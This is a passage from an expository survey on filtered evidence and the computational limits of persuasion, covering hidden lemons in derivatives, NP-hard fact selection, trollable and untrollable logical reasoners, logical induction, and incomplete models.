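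The assumption concerns two ways of filling the pools. In one, every product draws its $D$ classes at random. In the other, the seller first picks a random group of products and a random group of classes, and each product in the first group draws $d$ of its $D$ classes from the second. Arora and colleagues assume that, for traps within certain size limits, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which method the seller used. Nobody has proved this, and it isn't known to follow from P and NP being different.

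Traps outside those limits are easier to find. For instance, two products in a large trap share more classes than two random products do, so a buyer can look for pairs that share unusually many. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest assumption that known algorithms allowed, and they say that better algorithms would reduce their estimates of the loss.

Later evidence supports the assumption only indirectly. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) reports that, for some sizes, finding a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as the well-studied problem of finding a planted clique, a group in which every two dots are joined. Researchers also test whether low-degree polynomials, which roughly count small patterns of lines, can detect a planted structure. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that this test has correctly predicted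 the limits of known algorithms for dense subgraphs. It also reports that counterexamples from 2025 and 2026 refute the general conjecture behind the test, that no fast algorithm can detect a structure these polynomials miss. The counterexamples use specially coded structures and don't give a way to find a booby trap.

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) removes the need to search for dense subgraphs. Certifying that an arbitrary graph has none seems hard, but mathematicians can construct graphs, known as expanders, that provably have none. In the ones Zuckerman uses, any small group of loan classes is spread over nearly as many products as possible, so wherever the seller puts the lemons, most of the affected products get only one. A regulator could require sellers to use such a graph, and buyers would only have to check that the sellers had done so. The guarantee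 holds even if loans tend to default together in a bad economy, but each loan can appear in only a limited number of products.

### How hard it is to choose the best facts

Speakers have limited computation too. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a speaker with a collection of facts, each of which rules out some possible states of the world. The listener assigns a probability to every state and updates on the facts he hears, without asking why the speaker chose them. Wojtowicz proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some selection of facts would raise the listener's probability for a claim to a given threshold. A proposed selection is easy to check by crossing out the states it excludes and calculating how much of the remaining probability belongs to the claim.

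The published proof that finding a selection is hard contains an error. It starts from exact cover, the NP-complete puzzle of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once. The proof turns each puzzle into a persuasion problem with a threshold of 100%, but it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. Take the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. No element is in all three and together they contain everything, so the persuasion problem has a solution, even though the puzzle has none because any two of the sets overlap.

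The case with a threshold of 100% is easy, so no repair can keep the threshold there unless P equals NP. For each state in which the claim is true, one can report every fact that holds there and check whether any state in which the claim is false is consistent with the report. If any report can achieve certainty, one of these does.

A different construction shows that lower thresholds are hard. Suppose a speaker wants to blame a fire on faulty wiring. There are ten equally likely explanations, three in which the wiring caused the fire and seven rivals. Three facts are available, and each excludes one of the wiring explanations and three rivals. The first excludes rivals 1, 2 and 3, the second excludes 4, 5 and 6, and the third excludes 1, 2 and 4. No fact excludes rival 7.

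If the speaker says nothing, the listener gives the wiring a 30% probability. Reporting the first two facts leaves only one wiring explanation and rival 7, so the probability rises to 50%. No other selection raises it above 33%, and reporting all three facts lowers it to zero. All three facts are true if rival 7 happened, so the speaker may be using only true statements to support a false claim.

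The general version has $3q$ rivals that facts can exclude, one that they can't, and $n$ facts, with $n$ greater than $q$. If the speaker reports $k$ facts and $u$ of the excludable rivals survive, the claim has probability

$$\frac{n-k}{n-k+u+1}$$

With the threshold set at $(n-q)/(n-q+1)$, a speaker who excludes every excludable rival must use at least $q$ facts, and he reaches the threshold only if he uses exactly $q$. Leaving $u$ of these rivals saves him at most $u/3$ facts, which is too few to offset the rivals that remain. So he succeeds only by excluding each of the $3q$ rivals exactly once. This is exact cover with sets of three, which is also NP-complete, so the theorem holds although its published proof fails.

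Wojtowicz suggests that this hardness helps explain why litigation and other kinds of persuasion have needed so much skilled labour. The theorem gives only weak support for this suggestion, because it concerns the worst case, and nobody has shown that persuaders usually face hard cases. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking can be easy. In the diamond auction, where each sign is independent evidence, the arguer names every sign that favours his client. Even when facts interact, a computer can try all of the roughly one million selections from twenty facts. A persuader also needs only a selection that works on his audience, not the best one.

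Checking isn't always easy either. Wojtowicz measures how much computation checking takes relative to the length of a complete list of the possible states, and that list can be enormous, as it was for the company with thirty divisions.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) instead studies a speaker who faces an ideal listener. For example, a job candidate chooses which of her qualifications to show, and a company decides whether to hire her. If neither commits to a policy beforehand, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding the best policy for a speaker who does commit, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does, is much harder. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time algorithm will in some cases fall short of the best result by a factor close to $n$, the number of possible states.

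The company can also commit by announcing which evidence it will accept. It can be right at least half the time by ignoring the evidence and always making whichever decision is more often correct. In the worst case, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than half of the best achievable accuracy, again unless P equals NP.

Both problems become easy when the speaker can make any true statement, however vague, as in Milgrom's sales game. If the only guarantee is that she can stay silent, her own best policy is easy to compute, but the company's can still be hard.

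## Steering beliefs with true theorems, 2016 to 2018

The speakers so far have reported facts about batteries, defendants and loans, which even an ideal listener would have to be told. Only a bounded reasoner can learn something from being told a theorem. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) proves that a speaker who chooses which theorems such a reasoner hears can push its beliefs almost anywhere.

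### Uncertainty about what follows

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a person who knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. The output might depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she hasn't calculated. She could eventually work out the digit by thinking, but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

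Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it assumes logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner whose probabilities are coherent with respect to full arithmetic must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this objection back to 1950. Some later proposals let the reasoner ignore an implication until someone has proved it, but they don't specify what probability the reasoner should assign to the digit being a 7 before then.

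An obvious compromise is to keep Bayes' rule and weaken the logic. The reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only with respect to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check with truth tables. The reasoner treats each new theorem as evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that no computable set of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a rich mathematical theory. The appeal of this approach is that each theorem a real reasoner learns may still bring it closer to consistency.

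### How a true theorem halves the odds

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is refutable if PA proves its negation, and undecidable if PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation. The reasoner is a program that gives every sentence a probability. Its probabilities are coherent with respect to propositional logic, and it gives no theorem of PA a probability of zero. It is unsure about some sentence $x$. A speaker, whom Demski calls a troll, wants to lower the reasoner's probability for $x$ and may state only theorems. The simplest proof that the troll can do this is mainly Scott Garrabrant's.

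It relies on the fact that no program can sort theorems from refutable sentences. Such a sorter would have to halt on every sentence, outputting "yes" for theorems and "no" for refutable sentences, though it could output either for undecidable ones. If it existed, a second program, Contrary, could run the sorter on the sentence "Contrary outputs 0", then output 1 if the result is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". PA can prove what any halting program outputs, so the sentence is refutable if the sorter outputs "yes" and a theorem if it outputs "no", which makes the sorter wrong in both cases.

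Now suppose the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above one half, conditional on $x$. A sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, so it would give every refutable sentence a probability below one half. Checking which side of one half a sentence falls on would then sort theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So there is at least one theorem $y$ with

$$P(y\mid x)\le \tfrac12$$

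The troll tells the reasoner "$x$ implies $y$", which means only that $x$ isn't true while $y$ is false. This is a theorem because $y$ is. If $x$ is false, the statement is automatically true. If $x$ is true, it holds only if $y$ does. By Bayes' rule, the odds on $x$ become

$$\frac{P(x\mid x\to y)}{P(\neg x\mid x\to y)}=\frac{P(x\wedge y)}{P(\neg x)}=P(y\mid x)\times\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}$$

and so fall by at least half.

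For example, suppose the reasoner starts with these probabilities:

| | $y$ true | $y$ false |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ true | 20% | 30% |
| $x$ false | 25% | 25% |

Hearing "$x$ implies $y$" rules out the 30% case, so the probability of $x$ falls from 50% to 20/70, or 29%. If the troll had stated $y$ itself, he would have ruled out both cases in the right-hand column, and the probability of $x$ would have fallen only to 44%. Although he knows $y$, the weaker statement lowers the probability more because it rules out only a case where $x$ is true.

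After the update, the reasoner is still a program with coherent probabilities, so there is another theorem the troll can use in the same way. If the odds on $x$ start even, ten such theorems bring them down to at most 1 : 1,024, a probability below 0.1%, and twenty bring them below one in a million.

The troll doesn't have to search blindly for a suitable theorem. He can write the Contrary program with the reasoner in place of the sorter, so that it calculates the reasoner's probability for "Contrary outputs 0" given $x$, outputs 1 if that is above one half, and outputs 0 otherwise. Either the sentence or its negation is then the theorem he needs. To find out which, he only has to run the reasoner's own program. (This assumes that the reasoner calculates exact fractions. If it only approximates its probabilities, one half has to become some slightly larger number, which makes little difference.)

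The same method can raise the reasoner's belief in $x$. Applied to "not $x$", the argument gives a theorem $y$ that the reasoner thinks is at most 50% likely if $x$ is false. Learning "if $x$ is false, then $y$" at least halves the odds on "not $x$", which at least doubles the odds on $x$. Twenty such implications raise the odds from 1 : 1,024 to at least 1,024 : 1. If $x$ is undecidable, and the reasoner gives some probability to every sentence that PA can't refute, its belief in $x$ never reaches 0 or 1, so the troll can make it swing between near-certainty and near-disbelief forever.

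*All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares this to the effect of the Banach–Tarski paradox on a mathematician's belief in the axiom of choice. The axiom implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning of such a strange consequence may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The troll also raises doubt by pointing out consequences, but these are strange only to a reasoner who hasn't yet proved them.

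The theorem covers sentences that someone will eventually prove, as well as undecidable sentences, for which full computation doesn't determine a probability. If $x$ is a true theorem that the bounded reasoner hasn't proved yet, an ideal reasoner gives it probability 1, but the troll can drive the bounded reasoner's probability below any positive level until the reasoner sees a proof. The troll then misleads the reasoner, in the sense defined earlier, using only true statements.

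A rival speaker protects the reasoner less here than in the diamond auction, where the arguers had four signs between them and could run out. A second troll can undo what the first one did, but both have an endless supply of theorems, so the reasoner's belief depends on who has spoken more recently or more often.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether the swings would stay within bounds if "$x$ implies $y$" were always followed by "not $x$ implies $y$". Together, the two statements are equivalent to $y$. This rule doesn't help, because the troll can choose "$x$ implies $t$" as $y$, for some other theorem $t$. The first statement, "$x$ implies that $x$ implies $t$", then means the same as "$x$ implies $t$", and the required second statement is a tautology, from which the reasoner learns nothing.

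### Learning that a theorem is provable

Demski's main theorem builds on Garrabrant's argument but concerns a slightly different reasoner, which updates on the fact that a theorem is provable rather than on the theorem itself. This reasoner accepts that whatever is provable is true. Demski wanted it to respond to a new proof in a way its earlier self had endorsed, and the earlier self could only plan for a proof being found.

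This reasoner is trollable too. The troll tells it that "$x$ implies $y$" is provable, where $y$ is a theorem. If $x$ is refutable, this is certain, since a refutation of $x$ yields a proof that $x$ implies anything. If $x$ is not refutable, "$x$ implies $s$" and "$x$ implies not $s$" can't both be provable for any sentence $s$, because together they would refute $x$. So the probabilities the reasoner assigns to each being provable, assuming $x$ is not refutable, add up to at most 1. If it gave "$x$ implies $s$" more than one half whenever $s$ was a theorem, it would give it less than one half whenever $s$ was refutable, and it could again sort theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. So for some theorem $y$ the probability is at most one half, and learning that "$x$ implies $y$" is provable at least halves the odds that $x$ is irrefutable. The reasoner thinks $x$ can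 be true only if it is irrefutable, so by repeating this the troll can push its belief in $x$ down as far as he likes.

Demski's published proof uses a lemma about the probability that $y$ itself is irrefutable, but one inequality in it is reversed. The lemma is false for a reasoner who is nearly sure that PA proves hardly anything, because such a reasoner thinks nearly every sentence is irrefutable. The theorem still holds, since the argument above doesn't use the lemma.

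When the reasoner updates on theorems directly, the troll can change its belief in any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. When it updates on provability instead, the troll can lower its belief in $x$ only while the reasoner is unsure whether $x$ is refutable, and raise it only while the reasoner is unsure whether $x$ is provable. If the reasoner became certain that $x$ was undecidable, the troll could no longer change its belief in $x$.

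But for some undecidable sentences, the reasoner never rules out either a proof or a refutation. If it always ruled out one or the other, we could separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting to see which it ruled out first, and no algorithm can do that. Demski proves that a troll can take any sequence of theorems the reasoner was going to hear and insert extra theorems that make its belief in some sentence swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

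### Why predicting the troll doesn't help

Demski hoped, without much confidence, that some reasoner might be safe from every troll with less computing power than itself. A fast enough reasoner might learn to predict the troll's next statement, and its beliefs would not change when it heard a statement it fully expected.

A second argument from 2016 rules this out. The troll needs no knowledge of the listener and no cleverness. He runs a simple program that lists every theorem of PA in turn, $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and so on, and announces "$x$ implies $y_1$", "$x$ implies $y_2$", and so on down the list. All of these are certain if $x$ is false, so after $n$ announcements he has multiplied the original odds on $x$ by

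$$P(y_1\wedge y_2\wedge\dots\wedge y_n\mid x)$$

This number can only fall or stay the same as $n$ grows. If it levelled off at some positive value, such as 20%, it would drop to 25% or less after enough announcements. From then on, given $x$ and the theorems used so far, the reasoner would think it at least 80% likely that all the remaining theorems were true together, since 20 is 80% of 25. It would then give every theorem at least 80% and every refutable sentence at most 20%, so it could tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. The number therefore can't level off above zero, and the odds on $x$ go to zero as well.

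Predicting the troll well slows him down but does not stop him. If his $n$th statement multiplies the odds by $1-1/(n+1)$, the reasoner is predicting him better and better. The hundredth statement lowers the odds by only about 1%, and the thousandth by about 0.1%. Yet after $n$ statements, the odds have fallen to $1/(n+1)$ of their starting value. The reasoner would be safe if the $n$th statement multiplied the odds by $1-1/(n+1)^2$, because all the statements together would never more than halve the odds. The argument shows that no computable reasoner of this kind can predict the troll that well, even if it has far more processing power than he does and is excellent at spotting patterns.

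The argument does not include an estimate of how long this takes. If the reasoner predicts well, the fixed list might need an astronomical number of statements to do what the Contrary program does in ten.

A reasoner can defend itself against an outside troll who says "$x$ implies $y$" if it has already proved $y$, because it then learns nothing from the statement. This defence works only if the reasoner found $y$ in the course of its own work. If it looked for $y$ because it expected the troll to mention it, the troll is still deciding what the reasoner thinks about.

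### Misleading oneself

Demski was less worried about trolls than about reasoners that mislead themselves. A reasoner that proves its own theorems has to prove them in some order, and the troll can represent a bad order. For example, a mathematician who suspects that a conjecture is false might spend ten years deriving consequences from it, hoping to reach a contradiction. She finds none, but each consequence surprises her a little and lowers her confidence in the conjecture. If she had spent the decade deriving consequences from its negation, she might now be nearly sure that the conjecture was true.

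Under Bayes' rule, learning the same theorems in a different order leads to the same beliefs. But PA has infinitely many theorems, and the order determines which ones a reasoner has learned by any given day. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asks whether a reasoner should follow some principle in choosing which proofs to look at next, but doesn't offer one.

Demski also saw a conflict in how a reasoner should respond to proofs. Bayesian updating lets the troll steer its beliefs, but if it responds in another way, its earlier self would seem to have a reason to make it use Bayes' rule instead. The conflict may be milder than it looks, because a person can trust her future judgement, and make the same plans that she would make later, without being able to say now how she will react to each proof. When working out that reaction takes more computation than she has today, her later beliefs don't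 have to match the conditional probabilities she holds now.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski and Garrabrant worked on these problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a discussion there, someone suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from, as the naive listener did in the coin example. Demski agreed but didn't know how to model a troll this way.

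*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a solution by Sam Eisenstat. Every sentence has a positive weight $\mu$, and the weights add up to 1. A random process draws sentences one at a time according to these weights, adding each to a list unless it contradicts the list so far under propositional logic. The reasoner's probability for $x$ is the chance that $x$ ever appears on the list. Either $x$ or "not $x$" will eventually appear, so their probabilities add up to 1.

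Demski had used a similar random list before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list's order as the order in which truths are announced. If the fifth announcement is a theorem $t$, the reasoner updates on "the fifth sentence on the list is $t$", not on "$t$ is true", and then continues drawing sentences from there. An announcement affects $x$ only by limiting what can come later. For example, once "$x$ implies $y$" is on the list, $x$ and "not $y$" can't both appear.

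Suppose that neither $x$ nor "not $x$" follows from the announcements so far by propositional logic. Then $x$ could be the very next sentence drawn, with a probability of at least $\mu(x)$, since throwing other sentences back can only improve its chances. The same goes for "not $x$". So however many truths the troll has chosen, and in whatever order,

$$\mu(x)\;\le\;P(x)\;\le\;1-\mu(\neg x)$$

If both weights are 1%, the reasoner's belief in $x$ stays between 1% and 99% until the announcements settle whether $x$ is true. Ten well-chosen theorems would have lowered the earlier reasoner's belief from 50% to below 0.1%.

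A computer can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. With weights of 1%, each draw has at least a 2% chance of settling $x$, so after 700 draws the chance that $x$ is still unsettled is below one in a million. Each draw requires a check for contradictions, which can take exponential time.

The reasoner's beliefs also settle down. Suppose the announcements never decide $x$, and take a finite set of sentences, including $x$, that carries nearly all the weight. If $x$ has a weight of 1%, a set with all but 0.01% of the total weight makes it 99% likely that the reasoner draws $x$ before anything outside the set. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, and announcements can only rule combinations out, so eventually they rule out no more. From then on, new theorems can affect $x$ only through sentences outside the set, which the reasoner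 rarely draws before $x$. Larger sets make the remaining changes in belief as small as one likes.

The probability settles on a value that depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of PA, its final probabilities are coherent with respect to PA, even though it checks only propositional logic on any given day.

This protection has two drawbacks. First, the floor is tiny for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a floor of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a floor of one in a million or more. A troll who picks any other sentence can move its probability across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, though he can't keep making large swings forever. Second, the floors have to differ between sentences that seem equally important. For example, "This program outputs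 an even number when given $n$" is a separate sentence for each $n$, and the floors must shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

The other drawback is that the reasoner learns very little. It treats announcements as random draws, with fixed weights, from whatever hasn't been ruled out. If it has heard a thousand statements that count against $x$, it doesn't suspect that the next will do the same. And if a program has printed a thousand sentences that all turned out to be true, the reasoner has no way to learn to trust the next one. It avoids being misled partly by making little use of patterns that a good mathematician would rely on.

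Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to add such learning. Besides sentences, this reasoner draws small programs at random, each of which reads the list of announcements and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit. One program might reject propositional contradictions, and another might reject any denial of what some trusted source has printed. The reasoner discards a program when an announcement contradicts its verdict, gradually leaving only the programs that match the truth. When the remaining programs disagree about a sentence, the reasoner weights each one by its probability.

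Appel offered only informal arguments that this would work, and soon found a problem. A sensible rule can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner foresees this and becomes nearly certain that the rule will stop applying at some point, however well it has worked so far.

### What logical induction guarantees

In September 2016, between Demski's theorem and Eisenstat's answer to it, Garrabrant and colleagues published a reasoner called a logical inductor. It learns patterns well, and its beliefs also can't be made to swing forever. It doesn't use Bayes' rule to respond to theorems.

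The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a source of proofs, such as a database that mathematicians add to, reveals more theorems. Traders then buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is any strategy whose trades for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

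A trader exploits the market if his possible losses are limited but his possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these by valuing his shares in every combination of truths and falsehoods that is consistent, under propositional logic, with the theorems revealed so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Before the proof appears, he risks 50 cents a day. Afterwards, he makes 50 cents a day with no risk, so he exploits the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

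Trades must also vary continuously with prices. Otherwise there would be no good price for the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or above it is false, so everyone should sell. If traders have to move smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable sequence of revealed theorems, some program produces such prices. Each day, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders into one trader and looks for prices at which this trader has almost nothing to gain.

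The theorem covers sequences that a troll has chosen, and he can't keep beliefs swinging forever because a trader could profit from the swings. Suppose the price of $x$ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents per swing and never risking more than 40. No trader can exploit the market this way, so every price must settle down.

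Other guarantees follow in much the same way, by describing a trader who would profit if they failed:

- In the limit, every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and the probabilities as a whole are coherent with respect to PA, or whatever theory the proofs come from.
- The limiting probability of an undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. He would spend at most $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1.
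- If an efficient program lists a series of theorems, one for each day, the reasoner eventually gives each one a probability close to 1 by its own day, even if the proof won't appear until much later.

Eisenstat's reasoner lacks the last of these. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The reasoner eventually becomes nearly certain that the program's $n$th output will be one of those numbers, long before anyone could run the program to check. If the reasoner has no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

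These guarantees concern the long run and don't limit how wrong the reasoner can be on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if every price is set to zero for the first trillion days. The definition also doesn't limit how long a logical inductor can take to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor.

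A reasoner can behave well in the limit and still behave badly now. For example, it could give both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" a probability of 100% until the program finishes, then correct itself, and its limiting beliefs about that program would be perfect. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, make the same criticism of earlier algorithms that become coherent only in the limit. Logical induction does better because its probabilities for whole series of related claims come to fit together before anyone has proved the individual claims, although this too happens only after some unknown day.

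A troll cannot keep a logical inductor's beliefs swinging forever, but the definition doesn't rule out his making it hold a false belief on the day it makes a decision. Eisenstat's reasoner has a limit that applies every day, but for most sentences the limit is too close to 0 or 1 to be of much use. Neither reasoner tries to work out why the speaker chose these theorems and not others. Researchers showed in 2020 that working this out can be uncomputable even when the speaker is honest.

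## When allowing for a speaker's selection cannot be computed, 2020 onwards

The standard advice about filtered evidence is to update on the speaker's choice to say X, not just on X itself. The bidder who faced the clever arguer could do this by counting the possible arrangements of four signs. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that for some speakers no program could do the calculation, however long it ran. The speaker in his argument is honest, and simple enough that the listener can predict the next statement.

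### Four properties that conflict

Demski's listener hears an endless series of statements. It has beliefs about what the speaker will say and beliefs about what is true. According to Demski, no listener who updates by Bayes' rule can have all of these properties:

- It considers a rich range of speakers. For any set of statements that a program could list, it gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
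- It believes the speaker is honest. If it learned that the hundredth statement would be X, it would be certain of X.
- It is minimally consistent. Its probabilities for a sentence and for that sentence's negation never add up to more than 1.
- Its beliefs are computable, meaning that a program can calculate each of its probabilities.

The consistency requirement is very weak. A listener can meet it without noticing that any sentence implies any other.

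The proof uses a speaker who lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA). He goes through every string of symbols in order and checks whether it is a proof. If it is, he announces the theorem it proves, and if it isn't, he says "1 = 1". A listener who runs the same program is never surprised.

Suppose the listener initially gives this speaker a probability of 0.1%. As the expected statements arrive, they rule out rival hypotheses that predicted something else. As $n$ grows, the listener's prior probability for the first $n$ statements falls towards its prior probability for the whole infinite list. Once the first probability is less than 1.1 times the second, the listener is over 90% sure that the speaker will follow the list forever.

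Now take any theorem X. The list reaches it eventually, say at statement $t$, so the listener must be over 90% sure that statement $t$ will be X. Since it trusts the speaker,

$$P(X)\;\ge\;P(\text{he says }X\text{ at }t)\times P(X\mid \text{he says }X\text{ at }t)\;>\;0.9\times 1$$

Every theorem therefore has a probability above 90%, and by minimal consistency every refutable sentence has one below 10%. A program that could calculate these probabilities could sort theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

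Contrary, the program from the trolling argument that does the opposite of what the listener expects, shows what goes wrong when the listener's beliefs are computable. Suppose the listener gives "Contrary outputs 0" a probability of 60%. Contrary then outputs 1, PA can prove this, and the speaker will eventually announce "Contrary does not output 0", perhaps as statement eight billion. The listener can run the speaker's program to predict statement eight billion correctly with 90% confidence. It also thinks the speaker never says anything false, yet it still gives "Contrary outputs 0" a probability of 60%.

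The listener could avoid this mistake by looking far enough ahead, but it has no general way to tell how far is enough. No program can calculate, from the length of a sentence, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could decide what is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Predicting any single statement takes a finite calculation, but a belief about X has to account for every future statement at once.

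Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because he sketches the proof without fully formalising it. One missing detail is how beliefs about speech constrain beliefs about arithmetic. The proof needs the listener's probability for X to be at least its probability that the speaker says X and X is true, both at the start and after each update. Minimal consistency doesn't guarantee either, but if we assume both, the steps above seem to be enough for a proof.

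Trusting the speaker a little less doesn't help. If the listener thought each statement only 60% likely to be true, it would still give every theorem a probability above 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and every refutable sentence a probability below 46%. It would help if the listener trusted only a limited number of statements, such as the first trillion, and ignored the rest, because it would then only have to run the speaker's program for a trillion steps. But this listener would no longer believe that the speaker is simply honest.

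### Whether filtering is to blame

One reader of Demski's post asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are. For some theorem T that the speaker hasn't reached yet, the listener might think he is 1% likely to say T and 99% likely to say "not T". Demski replied that the listener's other beliefs rule this out, because it already gives more than half its probability to a hypothesis under which the speaker certainly says T, even if only at some enormously distant step.

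The reader then objected that honesty and filtering had little to do with the problem, which came from asking the listener to know everything the speaker would ever say. Demski answered that a Bayesian hypothesis already implies all its consequences, so it can't have any that the listener will only reach later. He added that each assumption by itself allows the listener to have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses.

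The reader seems to be largely right. If the listener also has a probability for the sentence "the speaker will say X at some time", honesty is unnecessary. The listener only has to believe that the speaker will never say both X and "not X". It then gives every theorem a probability above 90% of being said eventually and every refutable sentence a probability below 10%, which leads to the same contradiction. Honesty matters only for a listener that has no such beliefs about the whole future, because it makes the problem arise through beliefs about arithmetic.

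Demski accepted part of this. He had found the result while puzzling over filtered evidence, but thought it would be better presented as a limit on extending Eisenstat's untrollable prior. That reasoner stays computable by treating announcements as random draws, so it never considers a rich range of speakers. The result suggests that it can't consider all of them and keep its other virtues. (A logical inductor escapes because it doesn't have to make its predictions about the speaker fit its beliefs about arithmetic on any particular day.)

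The result still matters for filtered evidence because the standard advice is for a listener to form hypotheses about the speaker's rule, and that rule covers everything the speaker will ever say.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who commented on the post, proposed a remedy and illustrated it with a game. Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice questions. After Alice answers, whoever asked the question reveals the right answer, and Alice earns a reward if hers was correct. Suppose the questions are about arithmetic and Carol follows a program that Alice can run during the game.

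Alice can learn that the revealed answers are always correct. She then gets every repeated question right, because she remembers the answer, no matter who gave it. She can also learn that Carol follows the program, and then she gets all of Carol's questions right. Together, these facts imply that if Carol will ever reveal the answer to a question, Alice should give that answer when Bob asks the question today. Alice can't compute this joint implication, but she can still learn and use each fact separately.

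Kosoy calls what Alice learns an incomplete hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, while an incomplete one restricts only some predictions. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures over sequences of observations, where "convex" means that any mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set.

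For sequences of 0s and 1s, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which a program calculates the lowest and highest allowed probabilities that the next bit is 1. For example, the rule that every even-numbered bit is at least 70% likely to be 1 has limits of 70% and 100% for even-numbered bits, and 0% and 100% for odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian using this rule would have to decide how likely each possible pattern in the odd-numbered bits was. The incomplete model doesn't require this, because it assigns no prior probabilities to the measures it allows.

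Kosoy proves that, for any countable collection of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every model in the collection that is true of the sequence. The proof uses a betting market, much as logical induction does. If the forecast breaks a model's limits, some bet has a positive expected profit under every measure the model allows. In the example, a bet pays $1 when an even-numbered bit is 1. If its price stays at 50 cents, a gambler who buys it expects to make at least 20 cents each time. To keep such gamblers from winning without limit, the price has to rise to at least about 70 cents. Like the guarantees for logical inductors, the theorem concerns the long run and doesn't guarantee good forecasts on a given day.

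Demski liked what incomplete hypotheses could do, but they leave Alice unable even to conceive of perfect honesty, although to an outside observer she is doing her best to represent Carol's honesty in a form she can compute with. He found this philosophically unsatisfying and possibly worrying for AI alignment. He would have preferred a reasoner that could suspect perfect honesty and use approximations to reason about it.

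Kosoy prefers to say that believing something means behaving optimally given that it is true. By that standard, Alice can believe that the answers are correct or that Carol follows the program, but not both at once. In much the same way, someone can trust an encyclopedia completely and still have no opinion about the articles she hasn't read. Demski made a similar comparison with calculators and notepads, which also let a reasoner use resources outside its own mind.

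### Partisan news as a practical case

Demski's post used an endless list of theorems and had no practical example of the failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (RationalDino, 2023) offers one. A reader gets her news from two camps that each want to win her over. Both include some reliable sources, but she doesn't know how many. If either camp persuades her, she will believe most of its sources and distrust most of the other camp's.

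RationalDino treats the reader's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts directly affect which others. Updating such a network after one observation can be as hard as any problem in NP. Approximating the answer to within any error below 50 percentage points can be just as hard. RationalDino says this network is one of the hard ones, because one report can flip the reader from one camp's view to the other's. Sources can also make mathematical claims, perhaps disguised as claims about economics, and these claims would supposedly make some updates uncomputable.

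The hardness results concern the worst case, and nothing in the description shows that this reader faces it. A simple version of her problem is easy to compute. If the sources' errors are independent given which camp is right, she can calculate how well each source's record fits the assumption that a particular camp is right, then multiply the results. A thousand sources take about a thousand times as long as one, even if the last one changes her view.

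Allowing for a speaker's selection can be made computationally hard. Suppose each report says that at least one of three things happened, such as "the minister resigned, the bank didn't fail, or the treaty lapsed", and thousands of these reports mention some of the same events. Deciding whether they could all be true is NP-complete. But this would be just as hard if every source were neutral, and one commenter made a similar point about the essay. It isn't very interesting that updating on partisan news is intractable if updating on anything is.

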